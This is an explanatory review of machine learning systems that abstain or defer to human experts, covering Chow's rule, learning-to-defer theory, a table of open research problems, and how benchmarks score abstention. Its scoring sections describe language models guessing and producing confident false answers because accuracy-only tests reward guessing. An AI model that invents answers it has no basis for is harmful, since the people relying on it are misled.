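# Open research directions for machine learning systems that abstain or defer, and which problems are most tractable

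## What do abstaining and deferring systems do?

Most machine learning systems return an output for every input. A classifier built to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of a toaster as one or the other, and a language model will usually answer a question fluently even when it has no basis for the answer. Some systems can abstain or defer instead. *Abstention* means that the system gives no answer, or takes no action, on an input. *Deferral* means that the system passes the input to an expert, who decides in its place. Here "expert" means any person or model that receives the input, even one that performs worse than the system deferring to it.

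A chatbot abstains when it replies "I don't know" to a question about an obscure footballer's birthplace and nobody else takes up the question. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how deferral works in content moderation on Facebook and similar platforms: an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest. The usual theory of abstention assigns every abstention the same penalty, but the penalty for deferring a post depends on how well the moderators judge it, so a theory of deferral has to model the moderators too.

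*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons for a model to withhold a prediction, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right label from what it has. The classes may overlap, as when two patients have identical test results but only one is ill, or the model may be too simple for the true pattern. More data of the same kind fixes neither problem. A novel input, such as a reading from a broken sensor, is unlike anything in the training data.

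### Chow's rule

The oldest result in the field deals with ambiguity. C. K. Chow published it in 1970, and it follows from comparing two expected costs. Let a right answer cost 0, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost *c*, and let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is right. Answering then costs 1 − *p* on average, because that is how often the answer is wrong. Abstaining costs *c* every time. So the system should answer when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, which is the same as

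*p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, a right answer has none, and abstaining has a penalty of 0.2. The system should then answer only when its probability *p* of being right is at least 0.8. At *p* = 0.9, the expected penalty for answering is 0.10, which is less than the penalty for abstaining, but at *p* = 0.7 it rises to 0.30. The cut-off of 0.8 is called the *threshold*, and the system abstains or defers when *p* is below it.

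The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs £500 and an abstention £10, then *c* is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.98. With two possible labels, the more likely one is right at least half the time, so a system may as well always answer if *c* is 0.5 or more.

### Calibration

Chow's rule assumes that *p* is known. In practice, *p* comes from a *confidence estimator*, which is any method that scores how likely each answer is to be right. The rule works only as well as these scores do. Suppose an estimator gives a score of 0.85 to a group of answers, but only 70% of them are right. With *c* = 0.2, the system releases them at an average cost of 0.30 each, when abstaining would have cost 0.20. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors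 and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class to address this.

*Calibration* is agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Of all the answers that score 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Calibration alone is not enough for choosing which answers to withhold. A model that is right on 70% of questions and assigns 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no basis for withholding one answer rather than another. The estimator must also score right answers above wrong ones.

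For a single fixed cost, however, the rule does not need full calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with the same cost of 0.2, the decision is the same whether the probability of a label is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. The estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, and other errors don't affect the decision unless the cost changes.

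### Coverage and risk

Two numbers describe what an abstaining system does overall. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write the system as a pair: a classifier *f*, and a selection function *g* that is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. (They also allow values in between, for systems that abstain at random.) Then

coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

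risk = E[loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / coverage

where *x* is the input, *y* the true label and E the average over inputs. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the system answers itself, and *risk* is the error rate among those. A system that receives 1,000 questions, answers 600 and gets 30 of them wrong has a coverage of 60% and a risk of 5%. The 400 unanswered questions play no part in the risk, so a system can push its risk down by answering almost nothing, and neither number means much without the other.

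Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are reasonably good, also lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives the *risk-coverage curve*, which researchers often summarize by the area under it. To choose a threshold without assigning a penalty to abstention, one can set a maximum risk, say 2%, and find the point on the curve with the largest coverage within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in contrast to Chow's cost-based model. A laboratory with a contractual limit on its error rate needs the bounded-improvement model, while a bank that knows what a misread cheque costs can use Chow's.

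### Confidence estimators for language models

An ordinary classifier comes with a confidence score, the probability it assigns to its top label. A comparable score is harder to get from a language model, because it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and many strings can carry the same meaning. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10".

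The estimator that requires the least computation uses token probabilities. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the final answer, leaving out the reasoning before it. This needs no further answers from the model. But a model that puts nearly all its probability on the right amount can get a low score merely because it splits that probability between two ways of writing it, "10 cents" and "$0.10".

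Agreement between samples avoids that problem. The system puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks whether the answers match. In its plainest form, which *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses, the score is the fraction of samples that agree with the most common answer. *Semantic entropy* is a more refined form. Zhang and colleagues draw ten extra answers, put two answers in the same group when each implies the other, and compute

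*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, a seven-to-three split gives 0.61, and five groups of two give 1.61. Low entropy means high confidence. The price is ten more answers per question, and there is a blind spot: a model that makes the same mistake ten times also scores 0. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which exactly this happened, with the samples agreeing on a wrong result.

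A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a language model's hidden state, the long vector of numbers the model computes at each token, to predict whether its answer is right. Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state at the last token of the answer, using training questions whose answers they had already marked right or wrong. The probe adds almost no computation when the model runs, but it needs those marked answers, and in their experiments they fitted it afresh for each version of the model.

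The choice of uncertainty score affects how well a system abstains. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Cole and colleagues in which agreement between samples generally beat likelihood, especially on ambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern across three models and three sets of factual questions. At equal coverage, 59% of the answers withheld using the token-probability score were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy.

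The differences among the better estimators look smaller. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness, first from the meanings of 20 sampled answers alone and then with token probabilities and hidden states added. The chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.922 to 0.965 in the most favourable of nine pairings of model and test. In the other eight, the gain was under 0.04 and sometimes close to zero. So the choice between sampling and probing may depend on whether extra computation or labelled answers are easier to get.

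With any of these estimators, the model always produces an answer, and the system uses a separate threshold to decide whether to release it. This is called *selective answering*. *Abstention training* instead teaches the model itself to choose between answering and abstaining.

### When to defer

Deferral replaces the fixed cost *c* with the performance of an expert. Write *h* for the model, *m* for the expert's decision and *r* for the *deferral rule*, the function that decides who handles each input, with *r*(*x*) = 1 meaning "defer". In its basic form, the learning-to-defer objective of Mozannar and Sontag is to minimise

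E[ **1**{*r*(*x*) = 0 and *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + **1**{*r*(*x*) = 1 and *m* ≠ *y*} ]

where **1**{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. In words, the system pays 1 for every wrong final decision, whoever made it.

As before, the best rule compares expected losses on each input. The expected loss is 1 minus the model's chance of being right if the system answers, and 1 minus the expert's chance if it defers. The system should therefore defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. For example, it should answer if the model is 60% likely to be right and the expert 50%, but defer if the model is 95% likely to be right and the expert 99%. No single threshold on the model's confidence gives both decisions. If deferring has the same expected loss *c* on every input, the objective reduces to Chow's problem. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class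 Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) therefore treats abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant loss.

The rule also needs the probability that the expert is correct, which the system has to learn from records of the expert's past decisions. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that an expert may know things the model doesn't. For example, a radiologist may have spoken to the patient. The expert can then beat even the best possible classifier working from the model's inputs.

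Consulting an expert also takes time and money. Mozannar and Sontag account for this by charging a fee for each deferral, measured in the same units as errors, so a fee of 0.10 makes ten consultations count as much as one mistake. If the model is right 80% of the time and the expert 92%, deferring at that fee gives an expected loss of 0.18, compared with 0.20 for using the model's prediction.

| | Expected cost of errors | Fee | Total |
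|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers | 0.20 | none | 0.20 |
| The system defers, lower fee | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The system defers, higher fee | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The system should defer at the lower fee and answer at the higher one. The decision changes when the fee reaches 0.12, the difference between the two accuracies.

These accuracies must be for the input at hand, because overall averages can mislead. Suppose X-rays come in two equally common kinds. On the first kind, the model is right 95% of the time and the expert 90%. On the second, the model is right 65% of the time and the expert 94%. The averages are again 80% and 92%, so at a fee of 0.15 someone who looked only at averages would never consult the expert. Yet on the second kind, the expected loss is 0.35 for answering and 0.21 for deferring. A system that answers the first kind and defers the second has an average loss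 of 0.13 per case, compared with 0.20 for the model alone and 0.23 for the expert alone.

### From Chow to learning to defer

Chow (1957) treated the machine reading of printed characters as a problem in decision theory, with weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. He assumed, both there and in his 1970 paper, that the designer knows the relevant probabilities. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener, who used the name *selective classification*, asked what a system can guarantee when it learns from a finite sample. They proved that, with noise-free data and a finite set of candidate classifiers, a system can avoid error entirely on the inputs it answers and still answer most of them. It abstains wherever the candidates that fit the training data disagree, and the share of inputs on which it abstains shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. With infinitely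 many candidates, this guarantee can fail. In some cases, a system that uses linear classifiers and must never err has to abstain on every input.

None of this work includes anyone who handles the rejected inputs. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, added a downstream decision-maker to whom the model can pass an input, and proposed *learning to defer* as a generalisation of learning to reject. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then developed a training method and proved that it finds the optimal rule, given ideal optimisation.

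### One-stage and two-stage training

The objective above counts errors, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so researchers minimise a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. They do this in one of two settings, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) defines both. In *one-stage* training, the model and the deferral rule learn together. A classifier with ten labels gets an eleventh output for "defer", or one extra output per expert if there are several, and the system defers when one of these outputs has the highest score. In *two-stage* training, the model is trained first and kept fixed. A separate deferral rule then learns to assign each input to the model or to one of the experts.

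The argument for training in one stage is that the model can specialise. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the model can only draw a straight line between classes. A model trained without regard to the expert has to fit both groups and is likely to separate the classes in neither. With joint training, the model can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

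The example depends on the model being weak, though. In their analysis, the best possible classifier is the same with or without an expert, so a model with enough data and capacity to reach it gains nothing from specialising. One-stage training also requires training the model itself, with the expert's decisions available at the time. This is expensive for a large language model, and usually impossible for a customer who can reach the model only through a vendor's interface. Two-stage training leaves the model unchanged and needs only enough cases to learn the deferral rule.

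## Which problems have researchers called open, and which of those have been solved?

Four papers cover most of the problems that researchers in this field have called open. A survey of the reject option by Hendrickx and colleagues (2021, last revised 2024) ends with three directions for future work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes seven limits of learning to defer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviews abstention in large language models and makes suggestions throughout, many of them about training and evaluation. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) is a plan for a doctoral thesis on deferral.

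The lists differ partly because their authors work on different things. Leitão and colleagues wrote the 2022 list. Three of the four worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and their problems are ones that a team of fraud analysts would run into. Wen and colleagues say little about handing a question to a person. Only two problems appear on three of the lists: giving part of an answer, and moving beyond classification.

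### Experts and the records they leave

Leitão and colleagues use the example of a fraud-detection system that receives thousands of purchases a day, where a model handles most of them and analysts review only the hardest, perhaps 5%. The usual methods for learning a deferral rule need the expert's decision on every training case, but most of the company's records don't include an analyst's decision. The missing decisions could be predicted from the purchases that analysts did review, but those are the ones the model was unsure about, and analysts' accuracy on them may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the others.

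*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) shows how far missing expert records can be filled in under good conditions. A model learns to predict when each expert will be right, and its predictions replace the missing records. In the most extreme setting, it had 20 labelled images per expert, two from each of ten classes. The ten experts were simulated, and a fraud team's records are not evenly split between classes.

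A second difficulty is that experts have limited time. Suppose one analyst is better than all her colleagues at reviewing every kind of purchase. A rule that picks the best expert for each purchase would send them all to her, when she should get the ones her colleagues are most likely to get wrong. Leitão and colleagues called this a blind spot in 2022 but suggested no method for it. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) proposed one, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies the related problem of congested experts.

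They also objected to training the model and the deferral rule together, because a model that has specialised in the cases it keeps can't advise the analysts on the deferred ones, or take over if the analysts are suddenly unavailable. The remedy they asked for amounts to two-stage training. Of the problems on these lists, this one is the closest to being solved, since Mao proved that suitable two-stage losses lead to an error-free solution whenever the candidates include one.

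Missing outcomes are harder to deal with. If the system declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Leitão and colleagues discuss a partial remedy by Gao and colleagues (2021), who replaced labels with rewards. A declined purchase earns nothing, whether or not it was fraudulent, while an accepted one brings in revenue or a loss. Their method still needs a human decision for every training case. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) relax that requirement in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, where the system learns only from the action it took. But the system must then find out whether that action was right, which it can't do when it declines a purchase.

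The same method handles experts who come and go, and Mou and colleagues study experts whose behaviour drifts. Leitão and colleagues also raised a harder problem, in which fraudsters change their tactics in response to the system. Dang and colleagues let the inputs vary arbitrarily over time, but they assume that the whole sequence is fixed before the system makes its random choices, so their guarantee does not cover an opponent who reacts to the system.

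Hendrickx and colleagues complained that researchers often test abstaining systems on custom or even proprietary datasets, which makes it hard to say which method is better. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset made for learning to defer, is a step towards a common test. It uses simulated analysts because adequate real-world data is lacking.

### Answers and guarantees

When a prediction has several parts, a system can give the parts it is confident about and withhold the rest. Hendrickx and colleagues proposed this for structured outputs generally. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a version with clinicians, in which the AI gave its opinion on only some conditions. Wen and colleagues point out that a language model may say it can't answer but then offer a guess, which the usual metrics have to count as either an answer or an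 abstention. They suggest a weighted sum of the two.

They also ask whether abstention can be a "meta-capability", a skill that a model learns once and applies to any task. The studies they cite disagree. The R-Tuning paper, which trains a model on data that includes refusals, argued that the skill does not depend on the task. Feng and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of training carries over poorly to new domains and models.

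Montreuil's list is the most theoretical. It includes *non-realizability*, where no candidate model and deferral rule together make zero errors. Some of the strongest guarantees for deferral apply when such a pair exists. Such a pair rarely exists in real problems, and training can then settle on a worse solution than necessary, even with a well-designed surrogate loss. Dang and colleagues prove their result assuming a zero "minimizability gap", which holds for sufficiently rich sets of candidates but may fail for the simple linear ones they use.

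In the table below, "partly solved" means that work has begun but part of the problem remains. This work ranges from projects in progress to methods with proofs. The entries marked "untouched in 2024" are based on the survey by Wen and colleagues.

| Problem | Who listed it | State in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmarks | Hendrickx; Wen | Partly solved | *FiFAR* offers a common dataset, with simulated analysts |
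| Withholding or deferring part of an answer | Hendrickx; Wen; Montreuil | Partly solved | Clinicians have worked with a system that withholds some of its predictions |
| Tasks beyond classification | Hendrickx; Wen; Montreuil | Partly solved | Deferral methods cover regression, but Montreuil still lists ranking and structured prediction as open |
| Missing expert decisions | Leitão | Partly solved | Twenty images can be enough to start modelling a simulated expert |
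| Harm from joint training | Leitão | Solved | Two-stage training leaves the model unchanged |
| Several experts | Leitão | Partly solved | Mao and colleagues proved guarantees for routing, but standard training uses every expert's decisions |
| Limited expert time | Leitão | Partly solved | Newer methods respect workload limits |
| Outcomes hidden by the decision itself | Leitão | Partly solved | Gao and colleagues learn from rewards, but need a human decision on every training case |
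| Fairness | Leitão; Wen | Partly solved | Madras and colleagues penalised unequal error rates in 2018, but later methods often ignore fairness |
| Changing conditions and experts | Leitão; Montreuil | Partly solved | Dang and colleagues handle a changing pool, but not opponents who react |
| Abstention as a general skill | Wen | Partly solved | Studies disagree on whether training carries over |
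| Abstention in pretraining | Wen | Untouched in 2024 | Wen and colleagues found no research on it |
| Adapting to each user | Wen | Untouched in 2024 | They cite work on users' preferences but no system that adapts to them |
| What to do after abstaining | Wen | Partly solved | Zhao and colleagues (2024) turn unanswerable questions into ones that a document can answer |
| Languages with little training data | Wen | Partly solved | Feng and colleagues (2024) used multilingual feedback, but large gaps remained |
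| Protecting privacy and copyright | Wen | Untouched in 2024 | They state the aim without describing a method |
| Choosing a small or large language model at each token | Montreuil | Partly solved | Montreuil already had a project under way |
| Non-realizability | Montreuil | Partly solved | Some guarantees still assume the difficulty away |

Only one of the 18 problems is solved, and even that is debatable, because two-stage training may give up something valuable. The listed problems are broad, and the papers that respond to them tend to solve narrower versions.

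### Four tests of tractability

The clearest example of a solved problem is not on any of the lists. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proposed a surrogate loss that finds an error-free model and deferral rule whenever the candidates include such a pair. They could not prove or disprove that it also leads to the best possible rule when the candidates are unrestricted. About eighteen months later, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it does in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*.

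*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (December 2021) showed that people's accuracy changes with what the system tells them about a deferral, and called for evaluations with people in the loop. Nearly five years later, a few researchers have run such tests with real experts, but simulated experts remain common.

Four practical questions explain the difference better than importance does, since both problems matter to anyone who wants to use these systems. The four questions also fit the rest of the record reasonably well.

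1. Can researchers state precisely what would count as success? For the loss function, they could write it down as a theorem. Limited expert time also does well here: minimise the cost of errors while giving no analyst more than, say, 50 cases a day. Abstention as a general skill does badly, because it is unclear how many new tasks the skill must carry over to, or how well.

2. Can they get the data cheaply? A proof needs none. Simulated experts cost almost nothing, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* explains their popularity by the lack of large public datasets with several real experts. Clinicians' time is expensive.

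3. Does an experiment give its answer quickly? Researchers can train and test a deferral rule on stored images without waiting for anything to happen in the world. A lender who wants to know whether a decision was right has to wait for the borrower to repay or default, and learns nothing about the applicants it turned away.

4. Can one research group do it without changing how others behave? Anybody can release a benchmark, but it becomes a standard only if other people use it. Some of this happens without much organising: *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) takes its data from two earlier papers. Even so, the group that builds a benchmark can't decide whether the field adopts it.

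The loss-function problem meets all four criteria. Testing with real experts does poorly on cost and usually on speed, because researchers have to recruit participants and wait for them to work through the cases. On the last criterion, one group can run its own study with clinicians, but making such studies routine would require many other groups to change how they evaluate their systems.

A problem can meet all four criteria, and solving it can still leave the practical question open. A method for dividing cases among simulated analysts has a precise goal, easily obtained data and fast experiments, but its success is only weak evidence that real analysts would perform as the simulation assumes.

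### Why the record may mislead

Authors tend to list problems that they already know how to attack. Montreuil says openly that token-level routing, changing pools of experts and partial deferral were his own ongoing projects, and that he planned to finish all three within six months. The paper on changing pools, with Montreuil as joint first author, appeared at a conference the same year. Because that work was already under way, its quick publication is not evidence that open problems in this field are solved within months of being named.

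Leitão and colleagues suggest approaches to four of their seven problems, such as reinforcement learning for the missing expert decisions. Researchers are less likely to list problems that nobody knows how to begin solving, so the progress in the table probably overstates how tractable the field's problems are as a whole. This bias doesn't fully explain the progress, since researchers developed a method for the problem of limited expert time within two years, although Leitão and colleagues had suggested no approach to it.

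The tests share some of this bias because they come from the same record. They favour work that produces a paper quickly, and the lists may have too. None of the four lists includes testing deferral with real experts.

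## How should a system that can abstain be scored?

Language models are usually scored by accuracy, the share of all questions they answer correctly. Abstentions and wrong answers both earn zero, so guessing can never lower the score. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of naming a footballer's birthplace correctly, guessing earns it 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns it nothing.

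Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), give a short proof that abstaining never maximizes the expected score on a test that marks every response 1 or 0 and always gives abstentions 0. Whatever the test-taker believes about the question, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

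The effect appeared in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors. Its lead came from guessing more often. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's was 20.2%.

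Most popular tests share this flaw. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025, and nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". MMLU-Pro and GPQA, for example, are multiple-choice exams without that option, and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a broken fix. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses out of 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a model may still score higher by inventing an answer than by admitting it doesn't know.

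Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so a separate test for hallucinations (confident false statements) does little to discourage guessing if the main scores still reward it. Reporting calibration next to accuracy doesn't help much either, though one of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, does this. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% stated confidence each time, has no calibration error.

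### Penalties and open rubrics

The old remedy is to deduct points for errors. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If *p* is the probability of being right, answering has an expected score of

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 1 the threshold is 0.5, with *L* = 3 it is 0.75, and with *L* = 9 it is 0.9. This is Chow's rule again, with an abstention cost *c* of 1/(1 + *L*).

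A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, the system should answer when *p* > *t*. When *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), the two schemes always rank systems in the same order, because subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns the second scheme into the first. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward when explaining the rules to a model because it is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

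They propose *open rubrics*, which are test questions that state how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model that is 70% likely to be right cannot determine whether it should answer. Stating the penalty makes this possible, and also lets evaluators test the model on the same questions at several penalties.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four frontier models to see whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against hallucination. In the check, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. The table gives each model's average score without the check and then with it.

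| Model | Accuracy, rules not stated | *L* = 0, rules stated | *L* = 1, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also lowered every score under ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raised every score when the rules were stated. The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks because the instructions at *L* = 0 told the models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with one that picks the better of two answers.

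When the researchers applied *L* = 1 without telling the models, the penalty still removed the reward for guessing. The check helped all four models, and GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.28. Announcing the penalty lets researchers see whether a model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes.

They also ran the test at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9. Without the check, all four models had negative scores at both penalties, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. A negative score at *L* = 9 means that fewer than 90% of the model's answers were right, even though its instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer. How well a model can follow such an instruction is a separate problem from how to score the model.

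### One example under several scores

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take a test of 10,000 questions. Model A answers 5% of them with 99% accuracy, giving 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Model B answers 80% with 90% accuracy, giving 7,200 right answers and 800 wrong ones.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.95% | 72% | B |
| Right minus wrong (*L* = 1) | 0.049 | 0.64 | B |
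| Penalty of 3 | 0.048 | 0.48 | B |
| Penalty of 9 | 0.045 | 0 | A |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% | A |
| Risk (wrong answers as a share of those given) | 1% | 10% | A |

Model A does better on both measures of error, but it is nearly useless as a general assistant because it leaves 9,500 questions unanswered. A program that never answered would have an even lower share of wrong answers. Accuracy, by contrast, ignores B's 800 errors. The penalised score takes both right and wrong answers into account, and the models score the same when *L* is about 8.4. At *L* = 9, the penalty for B's 800 wrong answers cancels out the credit for its 7,200 right ones.

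These numbers don't show which model is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A may simply have a very high threshold. If we lowered it until A also answered 80% of the questions, A might get 93% of them right and beat B on every row of the table, or it might get 60% right. To find out, we need to compare the systems at *matched coverage*, where both answer the same share of inputs.

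### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows that comparison at every coverage. A system whose curve lies below another's everywhere is better at every coverage. Curves often cross, however, so researchers comparing a dozen methods need a way to rank them. The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

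Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this average gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number released, so each error counts heavily near the left end of the curve, where the threshold is highest and very few answers have been released. If the single most confident answer is wrong, the curve starts at a risk of 100% and falls only slowly.

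Their replacement, the *generalized risk*, divides by the total number of inputs instead. The area under its curve, the AUGRC, is the share of all inputs on which the system releases a wrong answer, averaged over coverages.

A small example shows the difference. Three systems each make ten predictions, ranked from most confident (1) to least confident (10). "Ranking quality" is the chance that a right prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. Both areas here are plain averages over the ten possible coverages.

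| System | Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Ranking quality | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| Second | 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| Third | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The first two systems have the same accuracy and ranking quality, yet the first has twice the AURC. Nearly all of the first system's AURC comes from its error at rank 1, which contributes (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.293. The third system is worse than the first in both accuracy and ranking quality but has a better AURC. AUGRC scores the first two equally and ranks the third last, because an error's contribution falls linearly with its rank, from 0.10 at rank 1 to 0.01 at rank 10.

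Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and better ranking than another but scored worse on AURC. A handful of confident errors out of 446 accounted for most of its AURC penalty, and the photographs behind them were ambiguous or mislabelled. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence estimators on five of six datasets.

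This is a good argument against AURC as the default for comparing methods. It is weaker for someone who plans to release only the most confident tenth of a system's answers, because then only errors at the top of the ranking matter. AUGRC also averages over coverages that such a user would never choose. Traub and colleagues suggest computing it over part of the range when some coverages are known to be irrelevant.

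Both areas count every error equally, however harmful, unless the researcher substitutes another loss. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends metrics that allow such a substitution, since accuracy often misleads when one class is much rarer than the others. For example, a cancer screening system that labels every scan healthy would have very high accuracy but miss every cancer.

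### AA-Omniscience

The best-known leaderboard score with an error penalty comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search. A grading model then marks each response as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*), and the test reports three numbers:

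net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score is the penalised score with *L* = 1, multiplied by 100, so it favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not by how much, so the rubric is only partly open.

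The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it is a poor measure of how often the model's answers are false. A model that answers every question and gets 99% right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it answered the remaining 1% wrongly instead of abstaining. In the earlier example, model A's rate is 0.05% and model B's is 29%, although only 10% of B's answers are wrong.

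When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have come fourth. They suggest a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold to one in three.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy but kept the penalty of 1. In early November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed a different leader for each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, compared with 11% for Carbon.

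The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.1 depends heavily on the penalty. Their published figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and that Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. If each gave the same answers under a different penalty, they would score as follows:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 59 | 68 |
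| 0.5 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 (the published score) | 54 | 46 |
| 9 | about 18 | about −130 |

With the smaller penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggested, the two scores would be equal, within rounding. The bottom row is probably unfair to Fable 5.1, since a model told that the penalty was 9 might abstain more.

### One headline number or the whole curve?

A single score like AA-Omniscience's is practical because people who choose between models want one number, and developers tend to improve whatever number gets published. Its penalty of 1 for a wrong answer is somewhat arbitrary but still better than accuracy's penalty of zero. A risk-coverage curve also needs a confidence score for every answer, and a model that abstains without reporting confidence scores gives only one point on the curve per run.

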